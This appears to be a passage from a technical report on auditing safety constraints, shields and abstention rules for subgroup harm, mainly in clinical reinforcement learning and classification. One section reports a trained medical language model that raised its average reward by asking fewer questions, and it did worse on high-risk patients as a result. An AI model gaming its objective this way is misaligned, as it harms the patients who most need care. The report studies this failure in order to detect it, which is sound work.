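The policy passes. Out of 10,000 episodes, 200 of the small group's 500 are dangerous, compared with 190 of everyone else's 9,500.

When the majority becomes safer, the small group's rate of dangerous episodes can rise even further without breaking the limit. For example, if the majority's rate fell to 1%, the small group's could rise to 61%. If the small group made up only 1% of patients, all of its episodes could be dangerous while everyone else's rate stayed at 2%, because the average would be just under 3%.

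Training can push a policy to concentrate failures in a small group. A common approach, the Lagrangian method, subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and raises the weight while the average cost is over the limit. A dangerous episode counts the same whichever group it occurs in. If the small group is hard to treat safely, the policy may meet the limit with less loss of reward by becoming slightly safer for the majority instead. To check for this, an auditor can split the developer's test runs by group and calculate the average cost in each.

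### Diabetes controllers on new patients

Kwon and colleagues tested whether policies trained under an expected-cost constraint stay safe for new patients. Their simulator covers type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump and type 2 without one. Each setting has ten virtual children, ten adolescents and ten adults.

Every five minutes, the policy receives 14 numbers, including a noisy glucose reading, the amount of insulin still active and the time until the next meal. It can then recommend insulin, food, both or neither. It has no information about the patient's insulin sensitivity, even though two patients with identical readings may respond very differently to the same dose.

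The researchers compared eight training algorithms. With each algorithm, they trained nine policies, one for every combination of diabetes setting and age group. Each policy trained on a single virtual patient in one-day episodes. They then tested it for seven simulated days on the other nine patients in its group, and repeated the process with three random seeds. The table shows the average share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL, with no shield.

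| Algorithm | Training patients | New patients | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.5 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 |

Time in range fell by roughly 8 to 13 percentage points for seven of the eight algorithms. A 10-point drop means about 2.4 more hours a day with glucose too high or too low. PCPO was the exception only because it never learned to control glucose.

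The researchers' safety targets were more than 80% of time in range and a risk index below 5. The risk index rises as glucose moves away from normal and weights low glucose more heavily. The seven working algorithms met both targets on average on the training patients, but none of them met either target on new patients.

Training on one patient is an extreme case of the averaging problem, because every other patient has no weight in the constraint. Kwon and colleagues chose this design to imitate a shortage of patient data. A controller trained on hundreds of patients might work much better on new ones.

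The averages also don't show which new patients did badly. If nine patients average 76% time in range, all nine could be close to 76%, or eight could be at 85% and one at 4%. The study's margins of error describe differences between random seeds, so they don't distinguish these cases.

### How the predictive shield works

When glucose is 80 mg/dL or above, the predictive shield checks planned doses against a forecast in four steps:

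1. The shield takes the insulin doses that the policy is most likely to choose and pairs each with every possible meal size.
2. A second model forecasts the patient's glucose after each pair.
3. The shield flags a pair if the lowest forecast value is below 80 mg/dL or the highest is above a threshold set somewhat under 180.
4. The shield makes the flagged pairs less likely, and the system chooses an action using the new probabilities.

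The forecasting model learns a shared set of glucose curves from many patients. For each new patient, it finds the mix of curves that best fits their recent data, so it can adapt without retraining.

In the fourth step, the shield multiplies the probability of each flagged action by e⁻⁵, e⁻¹⁰ or e⁻¹⁵, depending on the algorithm, then rescales all the probabilities so they add up to 100%. Suppose the policy gives a large dose a probability of 60%, a small dose 30% and no dose 10%. If the shield flags the large dose and uses e⁻⁵, the probabilities become 1%, 74% and 25%.

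The flagged dose is still possible, though unlikely. The shield also checks only the policy's top choices. Other doses get no forecast and no penalty, so they become relatively more likely when the shield flags the top choices. An auditor should look at how often the system takes an unchecked action.

The paper's appendix describes another rule that discourages all but the two lowest dose levels, one of which is presumably no dose, when glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Some of the shield's benefit may therefore come from this simple rule rather than from forecasting. According to the main text, the policy acts without interference between 60 and 80 mg/dL, so an auditor would need to check the code to see whether the rule applies between 70 and 80 mg/dL.

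### What the predictive shield changed

The next table shows how the shield changed time in range and glucose variability, both in percentage points. Variability is the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean), and lower values are better.

| Algorithm | Type 1: time in range | Type 1: variability | Type 2 with pump: time in range | Type 2 with pump: variability | Type 2 without pump: time in range | Type 2 without pump: variability |
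|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 | −2.6 | +13.5 | −6.7 | +5.2 | −2.8 |
| CUP | −0.2 | −0.7 | +4.2 | +0.5 | +3.7 | −3.9 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | −4.3 | +3.5 | −0.4 | +5.4 | −1.5 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | −1.2 | +8.0 | +0.04 | +11.8 | −7.3 |
| PPO-Lag | +8.1 | −3.2 | +14.2 | −5.5 | +4.5 | +4.4 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | −3.9 | +12.7 | −0.8 | +0.9 | +5.0 |
| TRPO-Lag | +5.8 | −0.4 | +4.1 | −0.8 | +0.7 | +5.5 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | −3.6 | +2.0 | −0.1 | +2.9 | −0.5 |

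Time in range improved in 22 of the 24 combinations and fell very slightly in the other two. This is good evidence that a shield can help on average, at least in simulation. The gains were largest for type 2 diabetes with a pump, where PPO-Lag's time in range rose from about 79% to 93%.

Variability rose noticeably in three combinations, all involving type 2 diabetes without a pump. Kwon and colleagues think rescue meals are the likely cause, because they quickly raise glucose that has dropped too low. The event rates fit this explanation. With TRPO-Lag, low-glucose events fell from 20.8% to 14.0%, while high-glucose events rose from 0.7% to 3.6%. That may be worthwhile, because low glucose is the more immediate danger. But time in range rose by only 0.7 points, so the larger swings could outweigh the benefit for some patients.

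In type 1 diabetes, low-glucose events became less common with all eight algorithms. The researchers write that high-glucose events did too, but their tables show small increases with four of the eight. With PPO-Lag, for example, the high-glucose rate rose from 1.99% to 2.39%.

The main tests assume that patients follow every recommendation the simulator accepts. When virtual patients followed only half of them, the shield still raised time in range by 2 to 5 points, but the gain for CRPO shrank from 9.2 points to 2.9. The researchers also picked the penalty that worked best for each algorithm and level of compliance, which makes these results look somewhat better than a hospital should expect. People who often can't follow the advice are worth testing separately.

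### Fewer lows and more highs

The rule-based shield in the same study uses rules like those in some insulin pumps. When glucose is below 70 mg/dL, it calls for food and blocks insulin. It also blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling. Above 250, it forces a dose unless at least 2 units of insulin are still active.

The table shows results for new patients with type 1 diabetes under two of the algorithms.

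| Algorithm and shield | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events | Time in range | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, no shield | 12.43% | 0.34% | 81.7% | 4.8 |
| CPO, rule-based shield | 1.83% | 7.11% | 82.7% | 6.0 |
| CPO, predictive shield | 5.52% | 0.17% | 86.9% | 3.2 |
| PPO-Lag, no shield | 13.33% | 1.99% | 78.7% | 5.5 |
| PPO-Lag, rule-based shield | 3.47% | 14.17% | 73.2% | 9.4 |
| PPO-Lag, predictive shield | 4.04% | 2.39% | 85.8% | 3.9 |

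The event rates can be compared between rows, but they aren't shares of time, since they and time in range add up to less than 100%. The rule-based shield was the best at preventing low glucose and by far the worst at preventing high glucose. With CPO, the shield raised time in range by a point but made the risk index worse, so an auditor who checked only time in range would have concluded that it helped.

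Kwon and colleagues blame the poor results on the overshooting described earlier and on the shield blocking insulin whenever glucose crosses a threshold, without accounting for what will happen next. The sharp drop in low-glucose events suggests that blocked insulin and rescue meals worsened the type 1 results more than overshooting did.

The rule-based shield may help a patient whose glucose often drops too low, but a patient who rarely has lows may get only the extra highs. An audit should therefore count lows and highs separately for each patient.

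A shield's intervention rate is a poor guide to whether it does harm. For the seven algorithms that had learned the task, the rule-based shield intervened on 19% to 26% of decisions and the predictive shield on 28% to 34%, yet the predictive shield usually gave better results.

The predictive shield also depends on a competent policy, because it works by adjusting the policy's own choices. When PCPO was used for type 2 diabetes without a pump, time in range was 45% under the predictive shield and 47% under the rule-based one.

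### Missing results by age

The diabetes study had separate policies for children, adolescents and adults, but its outcome tables combine the three. An average gain of 4 points could mean a gain of 4 for everyone, or a gain of 8 for adults and adolescents and a loss of 4 for children.

The only results by age are for the forecasting model. The table shows its average error on unseen data, in mg/dL.

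| Diabetes setting | Children | Adolescents | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 30.0 | 16.3 | 12.8 |
| Type 2 with pump | 20.0 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Type 2 without pump | 19.1 | 8.6 | 8.4 |

The shield's safety guarantee depends on the size of these errors. Kwon and colleagues proved that if the forecast is at most ε too high with probability 1 − α, and the shield permits only actions whose forecasts stay above 70 + ε, then glucose will stay above 70 with probability at least 1 − α over the forecast period. They set the threshold at 80, so ε is 10 mg/dL.

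They chose that margin because it was about twice the model's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL in another test. For children with type 1 diabetes, the average error in the table is three times the margin. The guarantee may therefore offer these children very little protection, even if it works well for adults with type 2.

This doesn't prove that the shield harmed children, because the guarantee for low glucose fails only when forecasts are too high, and an average error doesn't show whether they were too high or too low. The shield might still be better for children than no shield. But an auditor with access to the simulator should start with this group, simulating each child with the shield off and on and checking how often the forecasts were more than 10 mg/dL too high.

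### Higher average reward and worse high-risk cases

Training can also shift failures onto rare cases, even without a shield or filter. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a small medical language model on three simulated tasks: diagnosing chest or abdominal problems, handling medication refill requests, and adjusting blood thinner doses. Their study concerns the training objective, so it isn't evidence about shields or filters.

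In each task, the model asks about symptoms or test results one at a time, then commits to an action. The reward is

R = U − 0.03 × number of questions

where U is a score for how well the action suits the patient's true condition. The researchers compared results before and after training on this reward alone.

| Task | High-risk test cases | Average reward | Reward on high-risk cases | Questions per case |
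|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 2 of 60 | 0.251 → 0.285 | 0.160 → 0.098 | 2.5 → 1.8 |
| Medication refills | 7 of 60 | 0.318 → 0.431 | 0.195 → 0.032 | 2.8 → 1.3 |
| Blood thinner doses | 6 of 60 | −0.022 → −0.012 | 0.396 → 0.627 | 2.8 → 1.4 |

In the first two tasks, the model got a higher average reward by asking fewer questions, but it did worse on the patients who most needed careful questioning. For refills, the reward fell by 0.163 on the seven high-risk cases and rose by about 0.149 on the other 53. For diagnosis, the best possible strategy is to ask almost four questions per case, about twice as many as the trained model asked.

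For blood thinners, results improved for high-risk patients, meaning those at high risk of clots. But Murphy and Saenz found that the model had simply learned to treat aggressively after very little questioning. An auditor would also want to see results for patients at high risk of bleeding.

The diagnosis result is weak evidence because the test set had only two high-risk cases, and the earlier table of failure rates showed that two cases can rule out very little. The researchers repeated the experiment with three random seeds but used the same two cases each time. The refill result is based on more cases but only one seed.

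In a further test with more cases, the researchers trained a diagnosis model on example conversations that included too few emergencies. The model scored 0.337 on average across 200 cases, but −0.285 on the 14 high-risk ones. Reinforcement learning afterwards didn't reliably fix the problem, even when the model still sometimes chose emergency treatment.

### Limits that look beyond the average

Researchers have proposed several stricter limits, each of which protects small groups differently. To compare them, suppose no one should face a cost above 5 at any moment. The cost at the worst moment of an episode is 1 for most patients and 9 for a small group.

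| Quantity that must stay at or below 5 | Small group is 5% of patients | Small group is 1% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.4 | 1.08 |
| Average plus twice the variance | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| Average of the worst 5% of episodes | 9 | 2.6 |
| The small group's own average | 9 | 9 |

Every limit except the plain average catches the problem when the group is 5%, but only the limit on the group's own average catches it when the group is 1%.

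#### Limits at every state

A constraint on the expected cost of a whole episode can permit one very dangerous moment if the rest of the episode is safe. A limit at each step rules this out. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes limits that hold at each step on average from limits that hold with high probability.

A limit that holds on average at each state still averages over everyone who reaches that state. In the diabetes simulator, patients with different insulin sensitivity can have identical readings, so a policy could meet the limit for those readings while overdosing the most sensitive patients. The limit protects a group only if the state includes information that distinguishes that group.

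Zhao and colleagues aim for high probability instead. They take D, the highest cost at any step of an episode, and require

E[D] + k × Var(D) ≤ w

where w is the limit and k controls how strict the rule is. They prove that the share of episodes that stay within the limit is then at least

1 − 1 ÷ (k²ψ + 1)

where ψ is the smallest variance that D can have. If k is 2 and ψ is 3, at least 92% of episodes stay within the limit. The method doesn't require a model of how the system responds to actions, which makes it practical for robots, the researchers' main application. But the other 8% of episodes could all belong to the same group of patients.

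#### Limits on variance or the worst tail

The variance term gives some protection to groups that nobody has identified. Zhao and colleagues split the variance into two parts, one from differences between episodes with the same starting state and one from differences between starting states. If the groups start in different states, a gap between them adds to the second part.

If a group makes up a share p of patients and its average differs from everyone else's by Δ, that gap adds p(1 − p)Δ² to the variance. In the example, Δ is 8, so a group of 5% adds 3.04 and a group of 1% adds 0.63. Squaring the gap gives large differences more weight, but a small enough group still has almost no effect on the variance.

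Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list other methods that limit the worst part of the distribution. One limits conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 5%. This limit needs no group labels, so it is useful when the group at risk is hidden. It works best when the tail is no larger than the group. If the group makes up 1% of patients, a 5% tail also includes many ordinary episodes that lower the average.

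Estimating a smaller tail requires more data, since the worst 1% of 1,000 episodes is only ten episodes. A bad tail could also mean either that the same few patients are in danger every day or that everyone has an occasional bad day. An auditor can tell these apart by running many episodes for each patient.

#### Limits for each group

The most direct remedy for the 4% example is to apply the limit to each group, so that a group with dangerous episodes 40% of the time exceeds it. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) presents algorithms for a similar rule that sets a minimum expected reward for each group. The rule can cover overlapping groups, such as those defined by both race and income. The number of groups grows quickly with the number of traits, and ten yes-or-no traits define 1,024 groups. Instead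 of checking each group, the algorithms search for the one furthest below its minimum.

The reward in the researchers' formula is a total for each group, so it depends on how often the group appears. A group that accounts for 1% of the states can earn at most 1% of the maximum total, however well the policy treats it. A single minimum for every group would be impossible for small groups to reach or too easy for large ones. The researchers note that each group can have its own minimum, which would solve this.

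The guarantee also covers a random mix of policies. Suppose the minimum is 5, and a group earns 0 under one policy and 10 under another. Choosing between them at random meets the minimum on average, but the group would still earn 0 at a clinic that got the first policy. Eaton and colleagues describe a fix that counts only the shortfalls, so a surplus under one policy can't cancel a shortfall under another. They tested their approach on artificial networks, where the groups were sets of nodes with different numbers of connections.

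#### Group thresholds in a Medicaid programme

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025) applied group limits to real health records in *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management*. The Medicaid programme decides which members to contact and how, for example by phone or with a home visit. A risk model estimates the chance of harm, such as an acute health event, and a case counts as safe if that chance is below a threshold.

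A single threshold for everyone might label far fewer cases safe in one group than in another. The researchers tested two ways to set a threshold for each group:

- Equal coverage sets each threshold so that about 90% of the group's cases count as safe.
- Capped harm sets each threshold as high as possible while keeping observed harm among the group's safe cases no more than 2 percentage points above a target.

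With equal coverage, between 87.5% and 88.1% of cases in each racial group counted as safe, and the harm rate among them was 1.1% to 1.2%. Results by age and sex were just as even. The policy's estimated value was almost identical to that of the simpler methods, so the group thresholds did not visibly lower it. Basu and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because harm was rare and they used a deliberately simple way of estimating value from past records.

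Equal coverage can mean accepting more risk for some people. Suppose 90% of cases in one group have a predicted risk below 5%, and 90% in another have a predicted risk below 15%. A filter that accepts the lowest-risk 90% of cases in each group would treat a case with a 10% risk as unsafe in the first group and safe in the second.

The harm cap seems to have been too loose to protect anyone. It labelled more than 99% of cases safe in every racial group, with harm rates of 1.6% to 1.8%. The target appears to have been close to 1.1%, which would put the cap around 3%, well above any group's actual rate. An auditor should check whether a constraint ever changes a decision before crediting it with a good result.

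Equal coverage also left outcomes unequal. The estimated value was −0.127 for White members and −0.206 for those whose race was recorded as "other", where a lower number means more harm. The gap was the same under a simpler method that also aimed at equal coverage, and differences in health may explain it.

Groups with fewer than 200 records for setting the threshold got the single threshold instead of their own. This avoids unreliable estimates, but the smallest groups go without the protection the method is meant to provide. The researchers used the thresholds mainly to choose which records the policy learned from. They suggest the thresholds could also block risky actions when the policy is in use, which would make them a wrapper.

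These few studies vary widely in how they report results by subgroup. Basu and colleagues give results by race, age and sex, and Murphy and Saenz give them by risk level, while Kwon and colleagues combine the age groups. None of them measures how common subgroup reporting is across safe reinforcement learning. Kwon and colleagues note that earlier work on diabetes control mostly covers type 1 and assumes that patients in training and testing respond alike, which leaves little chance of finding a group that does worse.

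#### Limits on harm to individuals

A policy can be better for a group on average and still be worse for many of its members. Li and colleagues define harm as getting a worse outcome than a reference action would have given the same person. For an action a, a reference action a′ and patients in state x, the harm rate is

HR = P(Y(a) < Y(a′) | x)

where Y(a) is the outcome a patient would have after action a.

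In one example, four patients each have surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times produces the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the surgeries leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery the first time and medication the second lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter.

Their method subtracts a penalty proportional to the harm rate from the outcome. This encourages the policy to avoid harm but doesn't set a strict limit on the harm rate. That rate is also an average over everyone in the same state, so it can hide harm to a group that the state doesn't identify.

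The harder problem is that nobody can observe both outcomes for the same real patient. The harm rate depends on the correlation ρ between the two, and the data can't reveal it. Under one of the models the researchers use, the harm rate is

Φ((r′ − r) ÷ √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′))

where r and σ are the mean and standard deviation of outcomes after the action, r′ and σ′ are the same for the reference, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the action is better by 1 point on average and both standard deviations are 2. If ρ is 0, the action harms 36% of patients. If ρ is 0.9, it harms 13%. The same data fit both figures, so Li and colleagues recommend reporting results for a range of correlations.

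A simulator removes this uncertainty because an auditor can run the same virtual patient with and without the shield, keeping the meals and sensor noise identical. The auditor can then directly measure the share of patients whose time in range falls because of the shield. In a trial with real patients, an auditor could compare group averages, but any estimate of how many people the shield made worse off would depend on an assumed correlation between patients' outcomes with and without it.

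## Choosing a repair and deciding whether to deploy

When an audit finds that a wrapper harms a group, the paired records usually show which part needs fixing. The base model may be weak on the group, the wrapper may send the wrong cases to the fallback, or the fallback may handle the cases it receives badly.

### Matching the repair to the cause

In the 10,000-case example, the fallback is right on 36 of the rare group's 60 intercepted cases, and the base model would have been right on 50. To avoid lowering the group's accuracy, the fallback would need to get at least 50 of the 60 right, or 83.3%.

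Intercepting fewer cases at random would reduce the loss, but to eliminate it, the wrapper must not intercept the cases that the base model handles better than the fallback.

The next table shows what different repairs might achieve for the rare group, using invented figures.

| Repair | What changes | Group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 73.0% |
| Retrain the base model | It is right on 180 of 200 cases, including 55 of the 60 intercepted | 80.5% |
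| Correct the wrapper's score | It intercepts 30 cases; the base model would be right on 12 and the fallback is right on 18 | 83.0% |
| Improve the fallback | It is right on 54 of the 60 | 82.0% |
| Narrow the wrapper's scope | It no longer intercepts the group's cases | 80.0% |

Retraining, for example with group DRO or loss upweighting, suits a model that is weak on the group. But the retrained model in the table would reach 90% without the wrapper, so the wrapper lowers the group's accuracy by 9.5 points instead of 7. Retraining may also make the model more confident about the group and so reduce interceptions. The auditor has to repeat the paired test to find out whether it does.

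Correcting the score is a suitable repair when the filter reacts to surface features such as dialect, and adding a little dialect text to the filter's training data may be enough. In the table, this repair works even with the same weak fallback, because the wrapper now mostly selects outputs that are actually wrong.

Exempting the group from the wrapper is a quick but crude fix. It also removes any protection the wrapper gave them, so it's a poor choice if the wrapper was preventing a few very severe errors.

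Improving a human fallback may involve changing the mix of cases people see, as well as training them. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three rules for handing chest X-rays to a human. When the rules handed over about 10% of all images, they handed over 38% to 48% of the rarer class. The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 galaxy images each into smooth and not smooth. People who saw mostly one class were less accurate on that class than people who saw a more even mix.

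The researchers suspect that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt their own judgment, though this explanation comes from exploratory analysis. The task didn't require expertise, so doctors may react differently. Still, a hospital should test its doctors on the mix of cases the wrapper will send them.

### Abstention rules that take account of groups

Some repairs build group information into the rule for when to abstain. They differ in the data they need and in how much they guarantee for a rare group.

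| Rule | Group data it needs | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | The group of every live case, and labelled cases from each group | Nothing beyond what the test data support | Equally confident predictions get different treatment |
| Abstention across overlapping groups | Group membership in the training data | Few errors overall and little unnecessary abstention in each group | The promise is very weak for rare groups |
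| Conformal prediction by group | The group of every live case, and enough labelled cases from each group | The true answer is among those listed at a chosen rate in each group | Longer lists or wider ranges for hard groups |
| Fairness-aware deferral | Group labels in training, and for some methods in use | Usually no fixed error limit for each group | Records of human decisions on the training cases |

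#### Separate thresholds

With separate thresholds, the developer picks a confidence cutoff for each group. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) describes a method for adjusting an existing model's outputs. The developer sets each group's abstention rate and a fairness constraint, and the method searches for the most accurate classifier that satisfies both.

Equal abstention rates don't guarantee equal benefit. If the wrapper in the example intercepted 5% of the rare group, as it does for the majority, and nothing else changed, the group's accuracy would still fall by 5% × 23.3%, or about 1.2 points. That is much better than a 7-point loss, but the fallback would still be worse than the model for this group.

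Abstaining on uncertain cases doesn't by itself make a model fair. In the *FairlyUncertain* (2024) tests, abstaining reduced overall error but didn't make predictions more balanced across demographic groups. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) proposes a classifier that also rejects predictions it identifies as unfair and can explain why, but someone still has to make a better decision on the rejected cases.

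#### Overlapping groups

A person can belong to many groups at once, such as women, people over 80 and patients on dialysis. *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention* (Casacuberta and Kanade, 2025) describes a single classifier that abstains about as rarely in each group as a rule chosen specifically for that group would.

Each comparison rule combines two simple classifiers, one that never gives a false positive and one that never gives a false negative. The rule answers when the two agree and abstains when they don't. The new classifier must meet two conditions, where ε is a small tolerance:

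- Its average error, counting abstentions as zero, is at most ε over the whole population.
- For every group g, P(the case is in g and the classifier abstains) is at most ε above the lowest value that any comparison rule achieves.

To build it, the developer first trains a predictor h that estimates the probability of a positive label. The predictor must be calibrated, so that about 30% of the cases it rates at 30% are positive. It must also be multiaccurate. For every simple classifier c and group g, this means

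|E[c(x) g(x) (y − h(x))]| ≤ ε² ÷ 8

where c(x) and g(x) are 1 or 0. The system then abstains whenever h(x) is between ε and 1 − ε.

This works because every case in a group that a comparison rule labels positive really is positive, so multiaccuracy forces h to be close to 1 on average across those cases. The same reasoning applies to negatives. The system therefore rarely abstains where the group's best rule would answer.

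The weakness is that ε is a share of the whole population. Inside a group, the system is only guaranteed to avoid a wrong answer in at least

1 − ε ÷ P(g)

of cases. If ε is 1% and the group makes up 2% of cases, that is 50%. Raising it to 95% would require an ε of 0.1%. The system would then abstain on every prediction between 0.1% and 99.9%, and the multiaccuracy error could be at most one in eight million. Casacuberta and Kanade tested their methods only on synthetic data, so how well they would protect a rare group of patients is an open question.

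O'Neill and Costello take a different approach for categorical data. Their classifier abstains only if the evidence rules out both possible answers. For example, if exactly 50 of 100 people with identical records have the outcome, giving all 100 the same label would clearly be wrong. When too few people share a record to settle the question, the classifier uses evidence from the broader groups they belong to. This avoids withholding answers from people just because few others resemble them, but it could give them the wrong answer if they differ from those broader groups.

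#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a list of plausible answers, or with a range if the answer is a number. Researchers call the share of lists that contain the true answer "coverage", but "hit rate" avoids confusion with the share of cases a model answers. The method has three steps:

1. Take n labelled cases that the model didn't train on, and score each by how badly the prediction fits the truth.
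2. Sort the scores and find the kth smallest, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and α is the acceptable miss rate.
3. For a new case, list every answer whose score is no higher than that.

If new cases resemble the labelled ones, the hit rate is at least 1 − α on average. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, listing both answers amounts to abstaining.

If α is 5% and a group makes up 2% of cases, the lists could miss the true answer for everyone in the group and still meet the overall average target. The usual remedy is to run the three steps separately for each group. At a 95% target, this takes at least 19 labelled cases per group. With only 10 cases, k is 11, but there is no eleventh score. The system can then list every answer, which is useless, or use the largest score it has, which gives an expected hit rate of 10 ÷ 11, or 91%.

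In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on forecasts of brain measurements and cognitive scores for people in two Alzheimer's studies. The table shows hit rates for three high-risk groups in one of the studies, against a target of 95%.

| Group | One calibration for everyone | Separate calibration | Separate calibration with repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
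| Two copies of the APOE4 gene variant | 95.6% | 57.8% | 93.3% |
| Dementia severity score above 4 | 87.5% | 72.5% | 95.0% |
| Score below 24 on a standard memory and thinking test | 95.6% | 66.7% | 95.6% |

Separate calibration did worst because each group had so few cases. Across all the tests, separate calibration fell more than a point short of the target for 71% of high-risk groups, compared with 44% for a single calibration. The paper's abstract says the single calibration fell short in 57 of 68 combinations, but that doesn't match the 44%. The 57 probably counts combinations where either method fell short.

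A single calibration can also fail when a group's forecasts have unusually large errors. Ranges calibrated on everyone will be too narrow for that group, and collecting more data won't help.

The researchers' repairs address both problems. They still calibrate each group separately but reuse the data more efficiently, scoring each person with a model that didn't train on that person. This raised the typical number of calibration visits per group from about 17 to 78. The repairs also keep each group's range at least as wide as the one for everyone. The drawback is that the three groups in the table got ranges about 1.6 times as wide as a single calibration would give. Reusing data also weakens the formal overall guarantee from 95% to slightly under 90%, though the measured results were better. For people with both an APOE4 variant and a high severity score, who had only about 12 calibration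 cases, the hit rate stayed near 91%.

Other methods fit one adjustable threshold for many overlapping groups. *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) cites a bound of Kd ÷ (n + 1) on the error in a group's hit rate, where d is the number of adjustable terms, n is the number of labelled cases, and K grows as the group gets smaller. If K is one divided by the group's share, the bound for a 2% group with 20 terms and 10,000 labelled cases is about 10 percentage points.

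#### When equal hit rates make outcomes less equal

Equal hit rates don't ensure that people get equal help from the lists. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports randomised trials with 600 people and three tasks. In one task, participants saw a photo of a person for one second and chose that person's occupation from 20 options. Some participants got no help, while others got a list from a model. The groups were based on the apparent age of the person in the photo.

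Calibrating each age group separately cut the largest difference in hit rates from 11.4 points to 2.6. But it increased the largest difference in average list length from 0.75 occupations to 3.16, because the harder groups required longer lists. Longer lists are less helpful. Compared with no help, lists from a single calibration raised the odds of a correct answer by 34% for photos of younger people and 8% for photos of older people. Lists from separate calibration raised the odds by 37% for the younger group but lowered them by 9% for the older group.

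The fall for older people wasn't statistically significant, but separate calibration widened the gap in benefit on all three tasks. The researchers recommend aiming for equal list lengths instead. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, reached a similar conclusion using language models in place of human participants. But a developer could equalize list lengths by making the short lists longer, so an auditor should measure how accurate people are with and without the lists.

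#### Fairness-aware deferral

A deferral system can learn which cases to hand to a human by comparing the model's mistakes with the human's. The method in *Predict Responsibly* adds a penalty when false-positive or false-negative rates differ between groups. According to *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation*, that method requires each patient's group membership as an input when the system is in use.

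The newer paper's system, PecMan, avoids this. It trains a separate predictor for each group, then trains another model to weight each predictor and the clinician. A final component combines their answers. PecMan uses group labels only in training, so a hospital wouldn't need to supply a patient's race to get a prediction.

The paper reports better trade-offs between accuracy, fairness and clinicians' workload on public image datasets. But these methods learn from recorded human labels, which may not match clinicians' decisions in a live deferral system.

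### Showing the prediction with a warning

Sometimes the best repair is to let the human see the model's answer. Sargeant and colleagues compare abstention with "selective friction", in which the decision-maker always sees the prediction, with a yellow warning flag if the prediction is uncertain.

Their argument is about UK law. An abstention threshold that is the same for everyone may still be indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. For example, members of that group might wait longer and get less consistent decisions. The organisation would then have to show that abstention was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as reducing mistakes. That is harder if a less discriminatory option exists. Friction is one such option because it keeps everyone in the same process and doesn't discard the prediction.

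Sargeant and colleagues didn't test whether friction improves decisions, but they describe how it could worsen them. A model might correctly predict that a loan applicant will repay but attach a warning flag to the prediction. A prejudiced or nervous lender could use the flag as a reason to refuse the loan. The researchers cite work suggesting that most human overrides are no better than random or favour groups that are already better off.

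Suppose doctors see the base model's flagged predictions for the 60 intercepted rare cases, and they override 20% of the correct predictions and 20% of the wrong ones. For a yes-or-no question, they would make 10 of the 50 correct answers wrong and correct 2 of the 10 wrong ones, leaving 42 correct. That is more than the current fallback's 36 but fewer than the 50 needed to break even.

Friction looks more promising here than in a group where the hidden predictions are mostly wrong. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, showing clinicians poor predictions lowered their accuracy. A hospital could use its own cases to compare hiding the prediction, showing it, and showing it with a flag. It should report overrides by group, because nobody yet knows whether flags lead to harmful overrides more often in some groups than in others.

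### Three standards for approval

Even with good measurements, people can disagree about whether to deploy a wrapper.

One standard requires that no group be worse off than it would be without the wrapper. A safety measure should not make anyone less safe, and it's hard to tell patients in a rare group that they must accept more misdiagnoses so that others can have fewer. The paired test also directly measures whether a group is worse off. But the standard accepts any inequality that exists without the wrapper, and a small loss in one group could block a large gain for everyone else.

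Supporters of equal error rates object to that starting point. They argue that people with the same disease should have the same chance of a correct diagnosis, whichever group they belong to. If a model already misses far more disease in one group, a standard of "no worse than before" leaves that injustice in place.

The third standard is to minimise total harm, with severe errors counting for more. It treats everyone's suffering as equally important, including that of people in the majority who would be misdiagnosed if the hospital rejected the wrapper. Weighting by severity stops a system from accepting one missed cancer to avoid two trivial false alarms. But people may dispute the weights, and the standard can let most of the harm fall on a few people.

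The table applies the standards to five options. The fourth assumes that the hospital moves specialists from intercepted cases in the majority to intercepted cases in the rare group, and the fifth deliberately lowers the majority's accuracy.

| Option | Majority accuracy | Rare group accuracy | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wrapper | 92.0% | 80.0% | 9,176 |
| Wrapper for everyone | 92.3% | 73.0% | 9,187 |
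| Rare group exempt | 92.3% | 80.0% | 9,201 |
| Specialists moved | 91.8% | 88.0% | 9,172 |
| Majority made worse | 80.0% | 80.0% | 8,000 |

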